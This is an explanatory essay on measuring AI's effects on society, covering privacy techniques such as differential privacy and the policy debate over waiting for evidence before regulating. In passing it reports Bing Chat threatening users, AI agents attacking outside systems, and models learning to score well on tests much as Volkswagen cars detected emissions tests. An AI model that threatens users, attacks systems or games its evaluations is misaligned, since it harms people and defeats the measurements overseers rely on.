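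The simplest protection is aggregation, which means publishing counts and averages instead of individual records. But people can sometimes undo it by subtraction. Suppose a school reports that 12 of its 30 pupils used a mental-health chatbot in May and 11 of 29 in June, after one pupil left. Classmates can guess that the pupil who left was a user. Agencies therefore often hide small counts, as Anthropic's Clio system does with small groups of conversations, but this can also hide real problems. If 400 schools each have four pupils in serious difficulty and the agency hides every count below ten, all 1,600 pupils disappear from the school figures. The agency can still include them in a published national total.

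Asking for consent lets people decide whether to be studied, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 5,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users are severely dependent on it. If 30% of them agree to take part in a study, compared with 60% of other users, the study would include 1,500 dependent users among 58,500 participants. The measured rate would be 2.6%, about half the true rate of 5%. A user's consent doesn't cover other people in the conversation, such as a friend whose illness the user describes.

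Secure research facilities keep the records on computers that a trusted body controls. Approved researchers analyze them there, and staff check the results before releasing them. This makes it hard for researchers to copy records or publish something that identifies a person. People still have to trust the body that runs the facility and any future government that could change its rules.

Researchers in such a facility can use detailed records, so they lose little accuracy, but approval takes time and fewer outsiders can check the work. Removing names can also introduce errors, because the agency then has to match records in other ways. If it attaches a random pupil's exam score to 10% of the usage logs, a true difference of 5 points between users and non-users will appear to be about 4.5.

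Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that they reveal very little about whether any one person's data went into them. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M the procedure that produces the published figures, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, including a person's data can make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely. This guarantee holds whatever else an outsider knows, but it doesn't protect people from whoever holds the original records.

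A standard differential privacy method adds random noise to a published count of people. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 14 when the privacy parameter ε is 0.1. That hardly matters for a national count of 50,000, but it makes a count of 12 in a small town useless.

Continuous monitoring requires more noise for the same protection, because each new figure reveals a little more about the same people. Under the simplest rule, the values of ε add up. An agency that publishes a count every month for three years and keeps the total at 0.1 has to divide 0.1 by 36, which raises the standard deviation of the noise in each figure to about 509. A rise from 50,000 to 55,000 would still be clear, but a rise of 500 would not. Publishing quarterly would reduce the noise to a third, and more advanced methods can reduce it further.

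Privacy protections work best together. With the consent of pupils and parents, a chatbot company could replace each pupil's name with a code and send a statistics agency a few facts about the pupil's use, such as hours per week and how often the pupil asked for full answers. The agency would link these facts to exam results in a secure facility and publish only totals with noise added. This would keep the exam results from the company and the conversations from the agency. But researchers couldn't read the conversations either, so they would miss any harm the chosen facts didn't capture.

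## Whether decisions should wait for measurement

Linking chatbot records to exam results could easily take a year or more, and the findings would describe an older version of the chatbot. Schools, companies and legislators often have to decide sooner. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Major laws typically take years to draft and pass, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

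### Rules that need evidence and rules that produce it

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued the same year that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before making major policy commitments.

The best argument for waiting for measurement is that wrong rules also do damage. Companies may spend money guarding against a danger that doesn't exist while a real one goes unaddressed. Supporters also want to know the marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to that of existing tools. If a criminal can get the same instructions from a search engine, restricting a chatbot achieves little. In the meantime, supporters favour laws that generate evidence, such as disclosure requirements and legal protection for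 outside researchers.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that a high bar for evidence favours inaction and benefits the companies that hold the data. They cite Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft announced in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers couldn't learn from it. They also point to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which delayed regulation by calling for more research.

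A recent case fits their argument. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that its AI development was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Still, a company's motives don't show that a particular call for more evidence is wrong. Tobacco companies demanded more proof when doctors already had plenty, but for many of AI's effects, the studies don't exist yet.

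More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies can sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as nutrition labelling rules do for food companies. Poor evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule sooner, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

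The distinction also affects how accurate a proxy has to be. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, so a ban on every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would block some harmless ones. If the law only requires developers to register those models, the developers of harmless ones would just have to do some unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws of this kind, including registration, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protection. Only two, incident reports and regular reports on uses and impacts, directly concern effects on people. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU required the regular reports.

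The two camps agree on a lot, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also asks policymakers to set up reporting that generates evidence. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, mostly regulates process.

Critics warn that such rules could gradually lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that reports can lead to stricter rules only by persuading people that stricter rules are needed. Newsom's experts did recommend stricter rules, but only after AI agents had attacked outside systems.

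### When measurements stop working

Reporting rules help only if the reports measure something real. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that the same companies and competitive pressures shape both AI and its evaluation, so the evaluation isn't independent. It compares this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when American regulators learned that the company's diesel cars could detect an emissions test and change how they ran during it. The problem may be worse with AI, because a model can learn to do well on tests without any engineer intending it.

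Gasser and colleagues want oversight bodies to study why a benchmark stopped working, in addition to the usual response of replacing it with a harder one. Signs that a benchmark is failing include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top models that all score about the same, and benchmark gains with no improvement in real use. They also propose using several measures instead of one overall score, and having every major evaluation expire unless someone shows that it still works.

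They call this "oversight as inquiry". Ordinary adaptive regulation adjusts the rules as results come in, but it assumes the results are reliable. Under their approach, regulators would first ask whether they can still trust the measurement.

The claim that all metrics inevitably decay seems too strong. Models usually learn from a test only when a developer trains the next version on the results, or on something similar. Nobody trains a chatbot on the exam results of pupils who used it, so those results should stay informative for longer than a benchmark, provided schools don't teach to the test. Giving metrics expiry dates is also risky, because a company could go unmeasured if nobody has paid for a replacement.

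Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, acknowledges many of the same faults, such as leaked questions and scores with no clear meaning, but argues that policymakers who ignore evaluations will have even less information. Gasser and colleagues would mostly agree, since they describe measurement as unstable rather than useless. Manheim adds that information has no value if it can't change what anyone does, so companies and regulators need a plan for responding to results.

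Manheim also argues that even bad evaluations provide some information, especially when people understand what they measure. That condition matters because OpenAI might have taken its testers' doubts more seriously if it had not run a misleading user trial of the GPT-4o update.

### What a two-year delay would mean

How long governments can wait depends partly on how fast AI changes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

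Suppose official statistics take two years to appear. At the end of 2027, the newest figures would describe the end of 2025. Governments would have only one more year of data than they have now, and that year would predate the current generation of models. By the end of 2040, they would have figures up to the end of 2038. That would be 14 more years of data than they have now, enough to notice a trend, change a policy and see whether the change worked.

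Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Even a 20% chance is too high for a government to rely entirely on slow statistics.

Recent measurements of AI's abilities also go out of date quickly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a finding that the length of software and research tasks AI could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. If that length kept tripling every seven months, it would be roughly 40 times greater after two years.

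Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks exaggerate progress, and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower growth. But the real-world figures are also changing fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

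Fast progress in the lab doesn't always mean fast change elsewhere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that people and firms adopt gradually, which leaves time to learn from mistakes. The Danish pay data fit this view, since they show no detectable effect from chatbots two years after ChatGPT came out. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at absorbing harm than restrict AI because of speculative forecasts.

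In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that the framework might stop applying after a sudden break, such as AI that improves itself, but argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. If so, slow employment statistics could stay useful even if the faster forecasts are right. Statistics would be much less useful against a new kind of cyberattack, because attackers don't have to wait for thousands of firms to adopt it.

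The forecasts are shaky too. Less than three months before Lifland and colleagues' November update, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now think has happened. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, which is partly redacted. The blogger Zvi concludes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

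### Harms that monitoring can't undo

Monitoring is most useful when people can reverse a mistake. Suppose an AI product has an 80% chance of being good for society, with a benefit of 5 units a year, and a 20% chance of being bad, with a cost of 10 units a year. A government is planning for the next ten years, and it takes two years to find out which kind of product it has. The expected totals depend on whether the harm stops when the government withdraws the product or continues for the rest of the ten years:

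| Policy | Harm stops on withdrawal | Harm continues |
|---|---|---|
| Release without monitoring | 20 | 20 |
| Release and monitor | 36 | 20 |
| Run a small trial for two years, then decide | 32 | 32 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

With release and monitoring, a good product brings 50 units of benefit over the ten years. If the harm is reversible, a bad one does 20 units of harm before the government withdraws it, so the expected total is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 = 36. A trial delays the benefits by two years, which gives 0.8 × 40 = 32. If the harm is permanent, monitoring after release doesn't help, and the trial becomes the better choice. But the trial has to be able to detect the harm, and small trials often miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

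A good record so far is also weak evidence against a sudden disaster. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a one in ten risk of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would have been 39%. Earlier safety warnings were better evidence than the successful flights. Monitoring can therefore help with sudden harms if it looks for warnings and near misses, such as Waymo's cars driving into construction zones.

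Some decisions can't be corrected once they cause harm. Developers can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Similarly, nobody can take back encrypted files that thieves have copied, and the thieves can read them once they break the encryption. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that the US government and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, are urging a rapid switch to new encryption methods after recent advances in cryptography. A survey of data breaches would come too late to guide that decision.

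Companies sometimes act before there is evidence of harm. In 2025 several developers rightly added safeguards to new models without waiting for an attack, because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### What precaution can cost

Precaution can hurt people too, but its victims are harder to identify. If regulators had kept Waymo's driverless cars off the road until the statistics were conclusive, and people had made the same journeys in ordinary cars, there would have been roughly 840 more injury crashes, by Waymo's figures. No incident database would have linked those crashes to the regulators' decision. The statistics would also never have become conclusive, because the cars would have produced no data while they were off the road.

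A narrower restriction can avoid much of this loss. California, for example, barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. By contrast, a ministry that banned all AI tutors because of the Turkish maths trial would also have banned the supervised tutor that worked well in British schools.

Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced models. A pause would delay benefits such as new medicines, and some patients might die waiting for them. Nobody can reliably count these losses. But most of the benefits would still arrive later, whereas a large enough catastrophe would be permanent. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, the question on which forecasts differ and the evidence is weakest.

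### Who has to prove what

When evidence is missing, the outcome often depends on who had to provide it. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and went ahead with the release, although the institute wasn't able to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The safeguards may have been fine, but OpenAI had no obligation to prove it.

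Two months later, the US government made Anthropic take down two models without publishing its reasons, and the missing evidence hurt the company.

Drug companies generally have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. Applying that rule to every new chatbot feature would be slow, and a company can withdraw most features if they turn out badly. The rule makes more sense when a developer plans to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, because the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are public.

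Even then, no developer can prove that a model will never cause harm, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers now mostly decide this themselves, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check their decisions before release.
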